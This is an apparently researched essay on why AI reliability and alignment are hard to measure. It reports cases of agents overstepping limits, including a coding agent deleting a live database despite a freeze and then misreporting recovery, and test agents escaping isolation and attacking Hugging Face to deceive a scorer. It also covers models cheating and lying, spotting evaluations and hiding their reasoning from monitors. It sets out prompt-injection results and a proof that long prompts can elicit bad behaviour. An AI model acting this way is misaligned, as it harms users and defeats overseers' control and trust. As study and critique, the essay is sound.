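An operating system enforces privileges with code, whereas a language model is only rewarded for acting as if some instructions had more privilege than others. Guo and colleagues give three reasons why this training is difficult. A model may fail a training example because the task is too hard, and that failure teaches it nothing about which instructions take priority. When instructions conflict in subtle ways, another model has to judge the response, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.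 A model can also score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious.

They therefore trained GPT-5-Mini on very simple tasks that a short program could grade, including harmless requests that only looked forbidden. Across 16 tests, the model followed the higher-priority instruction in an average of 94.1% of conflicts, up from 84.1%. In conflicts between the system message and the developer, its score stayed at 86%. Its science and mathematics scores barely changed, but its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

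### How well the order holds

The broadest recent measurement comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asked for something the system message had ruled out. In others, an instruction planted in a tool's output interfered with the user's task. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

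| Model | Kept to the system message against the user | Kept to the user's task against planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models succeeded on 96.6% and 98.3% of similar tasks that had no conflict, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than a lack of skill. The July 2026 study predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and newer models may do better.

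*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a common diagnosis that models lack any mechanism for telling instructions from data or enforcing an order of priority. The second part is right, but models that resist planted instructions nearly every time clearly have some way of telling instructions from data. In place of enforcement, they rely on learned behavior, whose quality varies enormously from one developer to another.

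The pattern of failures suggests that many models have not learned to rank instructions by their source. On average, the 32 models resisted 94.0% of planted instructions to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.9% of those to answer in a different language. A model that ranked instructions by source would ignore both equally, while one that had mainly learned to avoid harmful-looking actions would produce this gap. The second model would also be easy to mislead in ways that look mild, and the 32 models resisted only 45.4% of planted instructions to misreport what a document said.

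A warning in the system message that tool output may contain untrustworthy instructions raised average resistance to them from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 went from 31.0% to 88.9%, so it could mostly follow the rule when it was stated explicitly. Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

Some models don't give system messages priority over users' requests. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on system messages and user requests that conflicted over format or style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for some the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal state which instruction it would follow. By altering that state, they raised its obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%. They tried this on one small model and four kinds of conflict, so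 it is only weak evidence that some models already contain the information needed for better control.

### Ten versions of one request

Models also break instructions when nothing conflicts with them. IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. The best models score above 95%. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds nine related prompts to each original. Three reword the original, three add a compatible requirement that isn't scored, and three slightly change the requirement or the task, for example to "around 450 words".

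Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of these groups in which a model meets the requirements of all ten prompts. If $y_{gj}$ is 1 when the model passes prompt $j$ of group $g$ and 0 when it fails,

$$\text{reliable@}10 = \frac{1}{541}\sum_{g=1}^{541}\;\prod_{j=1}^{10} y_{gj}.$$

Pass^k repeats one prompt several times, whereas reliable@10 uses ten different prompts once each. The models always chose their most probable next token, so hardly any of the variation comes from chance. The last column of the table shows what reliable@10 would be if the ten prompts were equally hard and the failures were independent.

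| Model | Original prompts | reliable@10 | Relative drop | reliable@10 if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

The drop of "up to 61.8%" in Dong and colleagues' summary is for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tested. Some drop is inevitable because, as with pass^k, a model must pass every prompt in a group. Wording also doesn't explain all of the drop. GPT-5 passed the original prompt and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups. Including the prompts with added requirements, some of which are harder, lowered that to 86.5%.

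The change in ranking is more informative than the size of the drop. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh on reliable@10, ahead of a model that scored four points higher on the originals. Someone choosing between those two by their original scores would have picked the slightly less reliable one.

All 46 models in the study are now at least a year old, but they span enough time to show a trend. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, reliable@10 gained 50 percentage points and the headline score gained 34. However, failures on the original prompts fell by a factor of nine, while failures on reliable@10 fell by a factor of three. As with repeated attempts at agent tasks, dependability lagged when measured by the reduction in failures, but not when measured by points gained.

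### One failure is enough

These averages describe what happens when nobody is trying to make the model fail. An attacker chooses the input, can try again, and needs to succeed only once. If a model resists 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A perfect test score doesn't rule out failures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on planted instructions in roughly 9,000 runs. If those runs were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 0.03%, or about three failures in 10,000 attempts. The more serious limitation is that McCauley and colleagues wrote their planted instructions in advance from templates, while a real attacker studies the model's replies and adapts.

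Guo and colleagues had people attack GPT-5-Mini and adjust to its responses. The new training cut the success rate of these attacks from 36.2% to 11.8%, and the model's average failure rate over all the tests from 15.9% to 5.9%. Both rates fell by roughly two thirds, so the model still failed about twice as often against these attackers as it did on average.

Training has similarly improved how models handle requests they should refuse. When the system message contained a safety policy, the trained model gave unsafe responses in 0.7% of cases on OpenAI's tests, down from 6.6%, and it became more helpful on general safety tests. For most products that is a large gain. But at a 0.7% rate, someone seeking an answer that could do great harm would get it after about 140 attempts on average, if each attempt were independent.

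Engineers in other fields set limits on rare failures directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target concerns accidental faults, whereas people using a language model may deliberately search for the rare inputs that make it fail.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of the NCSC's technical directors argued that training models to put instructions above data is doomed to failure. Such training probably can't guarantee security, since no test so far has shown a failure rate of zero against determined people, but it has worked well at reducing failures.

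### Can training make bad behaviour unreachable?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that no amount of alignment training can guarantee that a model stays within its limits. They prove, under certain assumptions, that if training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt will bring it out.

They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text,

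$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the small share of bad behaviour that training has left. The text a model has already read changes the balance between the two. After a prompt $s$, the odds that the next sentence comes from the bad source are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

If each sentence of the prompt is, on a typical logarithmic scale, $\beta$ more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, it multiplies these odds by about $e^{\beta}$. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and however small $\alpha$ is, the bad source eventually dominates. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and show that a prompt of

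$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of the bad source's.

The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, $\beta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 9 sentences. Training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would raise that to only about 12. Adding protective instructions at the start of the conversation helps more, because the prompt then has to grow in proportion to their length. The proof relies on a model's ability to infer from the text so far what kind of text should come next, and users depend on the same ability when they show a model a few examples to follow.

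How far the result applies to real models depends on how well its assumptions describe them. Splitting a model into two sources is harmless, since any probability distribution can be written as a mixture. Assuming that $P_-$ keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt is more demanding, because it means the model's chance of producing a bad sentence can never drop below a fixed level, however much text came before. A model that had learned to correct itself after a lapse would violate this assumption. If it had a 10% chance of recovering for good at each sentence, for example, its chance of still misbehaving would shrink towards zero, and there would be no lasting bad source for a prompt to bring out.

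The two sources must also remain distinguishable as the text gets longer, though Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds if the difference between them shrinks slowly. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable prompt exists. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model and examine it, so an attacker has to find the prompt some other way.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, using a version they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in for $P_-$. Text from the stand-in changed the ordinary model's behaviour within a few sentences, close to the three their estimates implied. This supports the mechanism, but only for mild traits such as agreeableness, judged one sentence at a time, in a model that is now old. It can't show that an ordinary model contains a lasting source of bad behaviour, because the researchers trained the stand-in to be one.

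The result also applies only to what a model with fixed weights will write. It doesn't cover filters that check the output or limits on what the model's tools can do. If a database rejects delete commands from an agent's account, it will reject them whatever the agent has read.

### The deleted database

Agents can cross their limits even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from the company Replit and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered them by hand.

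The agent later wrote that it had panicked and violated explicit instructions. It had violated them, but its claim of panic is not evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain its behavior will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has access to the real one.

The freeze existed only as text in the agent's prompt, and the agent's account still had permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. Both measures take the decision away from the model, much as the separate channel did on the telephone network.

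### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt's summary of the outside investigation (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

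METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, had said that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, although OpenAI had not built such a check.

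Better ranking of instructions would probably not have prevented this. No outsider had planted a command, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task. They joined anyway to get a passing score, the kind of motive that the reward-seeking experiments tested for. Greater capability made the consequences worse, because the agents divided up the work and achieved things that none of them could have achieved alone.

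The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove confidential details. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. METR says the removed details did not affect its main conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

The incident also shows how an average can make such behaviour look misleadingly rare. The vast majority of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack took part. The attackers were a small minority of all the agents that OpenAI launched, but most of the others never found the board.

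## Why is alignment harder to measure than knowledge?

Anyone can check whether a model knows a fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, by comparing its answer with a reference book. Evaluators have no such reference for a model's intentions, so they have to infer them from what the model does and writes, and the same behaviour often fits several explanations. For example, an agent that reports unfinished work as finished may have misjudged the work, or it may have learned to look successful.

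Alignment tests also require inferring how the model will behave elsewhere, including where nobody checks. A correct answer to a factual question about ethanol is useful in itself, but an honest reply in a test matters mainly as evidence of that behavior.

Progress tends to be faster where results are easy to check. An easy check, such as a program that verifies a formal proof, can serve as the reward in training and quickly show developers whether a change has helped. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version behaves well 92% of the time, up from 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the developer needs about 3,200 test cases for each version. A program can grade them overnight, but an expert who needs half an hour to read each record would take 1,600 hours per version, or 40 working weeks.

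### Where the contrast breaks down

Some questions about capability have no answer key either. In autumn 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to confidential evidence from the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Answer keys can also mislead, because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

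Some failures of control, however, are easy to count because doing so requires no theory of the model's intent. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

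But evaluators can count only the failures they find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no more cases of similar severity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of that search, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model judges another.

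Even a complete count of incidents would not establish their cause. In all four cases, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the mistake and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a different account of the incidents known by then, including the one at UK AISI. It blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Closing the internet connection would deal with a configuration mistake, but a model that will do harm to finish a task needs different training.

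Alignment is therefore harder to measure than knowledge, but not in every respect. Evaluators can often establish what a model did, even when it did something wrong. They have much more trouble establishing why it did so, which they need to know to predict what it will do next.

### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

A test with a good answer key can still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. The title refers to the practice of presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

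The researchers rescaled the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and the researchers used it as each model's capability score.

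Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and compared the rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and there are $n$ models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, it is 0.9. For comparison, the mathematics scores of the two main American college admission tests have a correlation of about 0.82.

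| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error (root mean square) | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 0.20 (with accuracy on one knowledge test) |
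| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on the first three benchmarks rose with capability about as consistently as scores on one capability test rise with scores on another. Scores on the last two fell as capability rose. More capable models were better at recognising right and wrong, but they also tended to be more sycophantic.

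The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of property. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of a model's confidence, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a knowledge test where calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. Another perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09. The second looks much better calibrated only because it knows more. Rabanser and colleagues include the Brier score among their reliability metrics for agents, so part of any improvement in that score may reflect greater accuracy.

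All of this describes models from 2024 or earlier. The pattern for sycophancy may have changed, because Queen and Zou found that one well-known form had largely disappeared by September 2026.

The correlations between benchmark scores and capability partly support the claim that reliability lags and partly weaken it. If a benchmark mostly tracks capability, rising scores can hide a lag in honesty. But a user who wants true answers benefits from a higher TruthfulQA score whatever produced it, and greater capability did make models' answers more truthful.

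Accepting only tests that don't correlate with capability as measures of alignment would also be a mistake. Any set of tests chosen that way would show a lag, because it would exclude every property that improves as models become more capable. Rankings also don't show the size of an improvement. If a safety score rose from 50 to 51 while capability doubled, and every more capable model scored slightly higher on safety, the rank correlation would be 1 even though safety had lagged badly.

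### First find out what the model believes

Ren and several of the same colleagues later built MASK to separate honesty from knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
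2. To establish the model's belief, the evaluators ask about the claim three times without pressure and, if it is a yes-or-no matter, add two questions about related details. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. Another language model reads the replies and records which answer each one commits to. A program then compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which measures honesty, and the belief with the facts, which measures accuracy.

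Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The table shows some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the two beside it.

| Model | Stated its belief | Evaded or had no belief | Lied | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 25.8% | 26.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 33.7% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 23.2% | 27.6% | 49.2% | 66.0% |
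| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 15.9% | 68.7% | 15.4% | 20.8% |

Every model openly stated its belief in fewer than half the cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more but score lower on honesty. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score.

The negative correlation between scale and honesty needs careful interpretation because the honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. A model that knows nothing can't contradict its beliefs, so the smallest Qwen2.5 model scores 84.6%, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. One correction is to count only cases where the model either stated its belief or lied. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lied in 49% of those cases and the largest in 68%, and the rate mostly rose with size in between. Ren and colleagues made a similar correction across all the models by dropping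 examples on which a model had no belief, and the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared under a stricter rule that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. The evidence is therefore stronger that honesty failed to improve with scale than that scale made models less honest.

The test may also partly measure obedience. Ren and colleagues left out direct orders to lie and obvious fiction, but some of their prompts ask the model to write disinformation or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A more capable model is better at giving people what they ask for, which might explain some of the extra lies. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model that writes a misleading press statement for a client is lying. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside the scenario, whether it had lied, its answer agreed with the test's label in 84% of cases.

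Researchers who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated result 86% of the time. This agreement is high enough to distinguish a model that lies in 27% of cases from one that lies in 63%, but not to rank models a point or two apart. The differences between developers are large enough to detect despite the imperfect agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash all had accurate beliefs in 79% to 80% of cases, but they lied in 33%, 45% and 48% respectively. Training choices after pretraining presumably account for much of the difference.

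All 30 models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates can't describe current ones. More recent evidence comes from cases where evaluators knew what a model had done and asked the model about it. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because the detection software may miss some attempts.

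### Models that notice the test

A model that behaves honestly only when it suspects a test can get a perfect score on an honesty test without being any more honest in ordinary use. Recognising a chemistry exam doesn't give a model the same advantage, because it could do worse on purpose but can't do better than its knowledge of chemistry allows.

Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese press report on UK AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

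Considering whether something is a test is not the same as concluding that it is, and a model that reaches that conclusion may behave no differently. But if it does behave differently, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose a model cuts corners on 10% of real tasks but on only 1% of those it takes for tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Evaluators will then measure a rate of

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.9\%,$$

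about a fifth of the true figure. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Evaluators would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real work, or records of real work, where nobody has set up the situation and the right answer is harder to establish.

A test can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake may do things it would refuse to do in ordinary use. But that belief can be false, in which case the model's actions can do real harm. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was attacking real systems while its instructions said it was in a simulation. Evaluators who see an agent break into a system during an exercise therefore have to know what it believed about its surroundings before they can interpret the break-in.

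In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists limitations of its case that its models are safe. One is that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### Solving problems without showing the work

Until recently, a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out, gave evaluators unusually good evidence about such beliefs. People or other models can read this text, and *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that it can show whether a model knows it is being evaluated and whether that changes its behavior. The METR investigators relied on it to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

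A model's written reasoning is useful if it helps a reader identify a particular aspect of the model's conduct, such as whether it is about to do harm, even if the reasoning doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. By that standard, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the reasoning worked better than watching actions alone, that longer reasoning was usually more informative, and that the leading models were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

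Reading an agent's reasoning matters most when its action looks innocent. An agent that recommends a supplier may have compared prices or simply guessed what its grader would like, and the recommendation may be sound either way. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that checks can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

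UK AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that this source of evidence is weakening. It tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working, and measured difficulty by the time a strong competition mathematics student would need. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

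In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' poor control over their reasoning as a reassuring limitation. By November, OpenAI's researchers had studied where this control comes from, along with the ability to reason without writing anything down. Base models that predict text better also reason better without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over what the reasoning contains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though it calls the measures of both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

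The difficulty of measuring alignment contributes to the lag in reliability, and better benchmarks alone can't remove that difficulty. When better pretraining raises a model's score on a mathematics test, it also removes some of the evidence that evaluators use to judge the model's intentions. Evaluators can check the model's answers as easily as before, but have more trouble explaining its behaviour.

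The evidence has limits, however. Silently solving a mathematics problem differs from silently planning to mislead someone, and UK AISI saw models leave things out of their reasoning only when it instructed them to, which doesn't show how often they would do so in ordinary use. An agent whose task would take a person days presumably still needs to write down far more than it can work out unseen. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI considers monitoring still useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. In its own post on the findings, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute writes that "Alignment is not solved", which is why it cares about oversight.

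### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company faces all these difficulties when it has to argue that its models are safe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". ai.rud.is' commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

Anthropic argues, in part, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It draws a weaker conclusion from each of these alone, using the terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger claim therefore seems to depend on combining them, which adds less if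 all four could be wrong for the same reason. If each had a 30% chance of missing a badly misaligned model, and they failed independently, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. If a single cause made them fail together, such as the model behaving well whenever it suspects a test, the figure could be as high as 30%.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made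 them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review.

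Their verdict is not evidence that the models are misaligned, because even a well-aligned model might fail to meet the standard if nobody has a good enough test. Ruling out a rare and possibly hidden fault is far more demanding than any exam. METR was reassured by evidence about what the models can't do, which evaluators are better at collecting. But they need new evidence for every more capable model, and it is becoming harder to get. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research have already saturated, meaning that the models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much further their abilities go.

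## Does reliability improve when developers work on it directly?

The simplest explanation for the lag is that developers have put far more work into capability than into reliability. If so, reliability should improve quickly when someone makes it the goal, as researchers have now done in several experiments.

### How much research goes into safety?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, these made up only about 2% of AI research, even though safety research grew by 312% over the period. The 2% is an estimate, because a machine-learning model identified the articles using a very broad definition of safety. The share has probably risen since, as safety papers have become much more common at the main machine-learning conferences.

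Article counts are a poor measure of safety work at the companies that build the leading models. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, lists the ten companies with the most safety articles. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, is on the list with 93 articles, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* points out that some safety research never appears as a public paper.

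In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify research listed on the companies' own websites from its titles, covering 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but a reader pointed out that Finke had apparently missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another reader objected that companies publish little of the work that improves their leading models. For example, if a company had 100 people working on safety and 900 on capability, and published half of the safety work but only a twentieth of the capability work, more than half of its publications would be about safety, even though only a tenth of those staff worked on it.

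Much safety research also has little to do with everyday reliability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, a category that includes hallucinations and coding errors.

### Grades for the companies

For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

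| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The grades cover areas such as governance, transparency and whistleblower protection, so they describe the company more than its models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

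The companies' grades match some measures of reliability but not others. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted planted instructions far better than models from xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. But xAI, which got an F, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in April 2026. Even where the grades match, effort may not be the reason, because the three companies with the highest grades also build the strongest models.

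### What customers pay for

Competition could explain why companies would neglect reliability. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in a December 2025 interview carried by Magzter that AI companies "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety". The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near dangerous limits, some of them citing what competitors might do.

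Rankings mostly reward a model's best performance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that topping leaderboards can help companies win customers and hire staff. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra described the model's scores as "the maximum at any effort". On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, the model scored 99.9% with especially powerful supporting software and 63% with the benchmark's standard software. User ratings don't correct for this, because users tend to prefer flattering answers.

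One argument for working on reliability is that business customers need it and will pay for it. Suppose a clerk takes five minutes to process a refund, two minutes to check one processed by an AI agent, and 20 minutes to correct a mistake. The agent saves time only if it gets fewer than 15% of refunds wrong. At a 5% error rate, each refund still takes the clerk three minutes on average, two of them for checking. If the error rate fell to 1% and the company stopped checking, the average would be 12 seconds. The last few percentage points of reliability are therefore worth more to this company than the earlier ones.

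Developers advertise reliability. OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records an earlier OpenAI claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on questions about medicine, law and finance.

Customers can't easily check such figures, however, so a company willing to pay for a more dependable model may not know which one to buy. Forlini found that after publishing the announcement, OpenAI changed Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% and then back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even include the number of questions in the test.

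The research shares and the commercial argument cannot show that more effort would close the gap. Few people may work on a problem because they have overlooked it, or because earlier attempts made little progress. Work on capability can also improve reliability as a side effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so the model's lower hallucination rate could have come from any of them. To separate these causes, researchers need to keep the model and the data the same and change only what the training rewards.

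### Rewarding honest confidence

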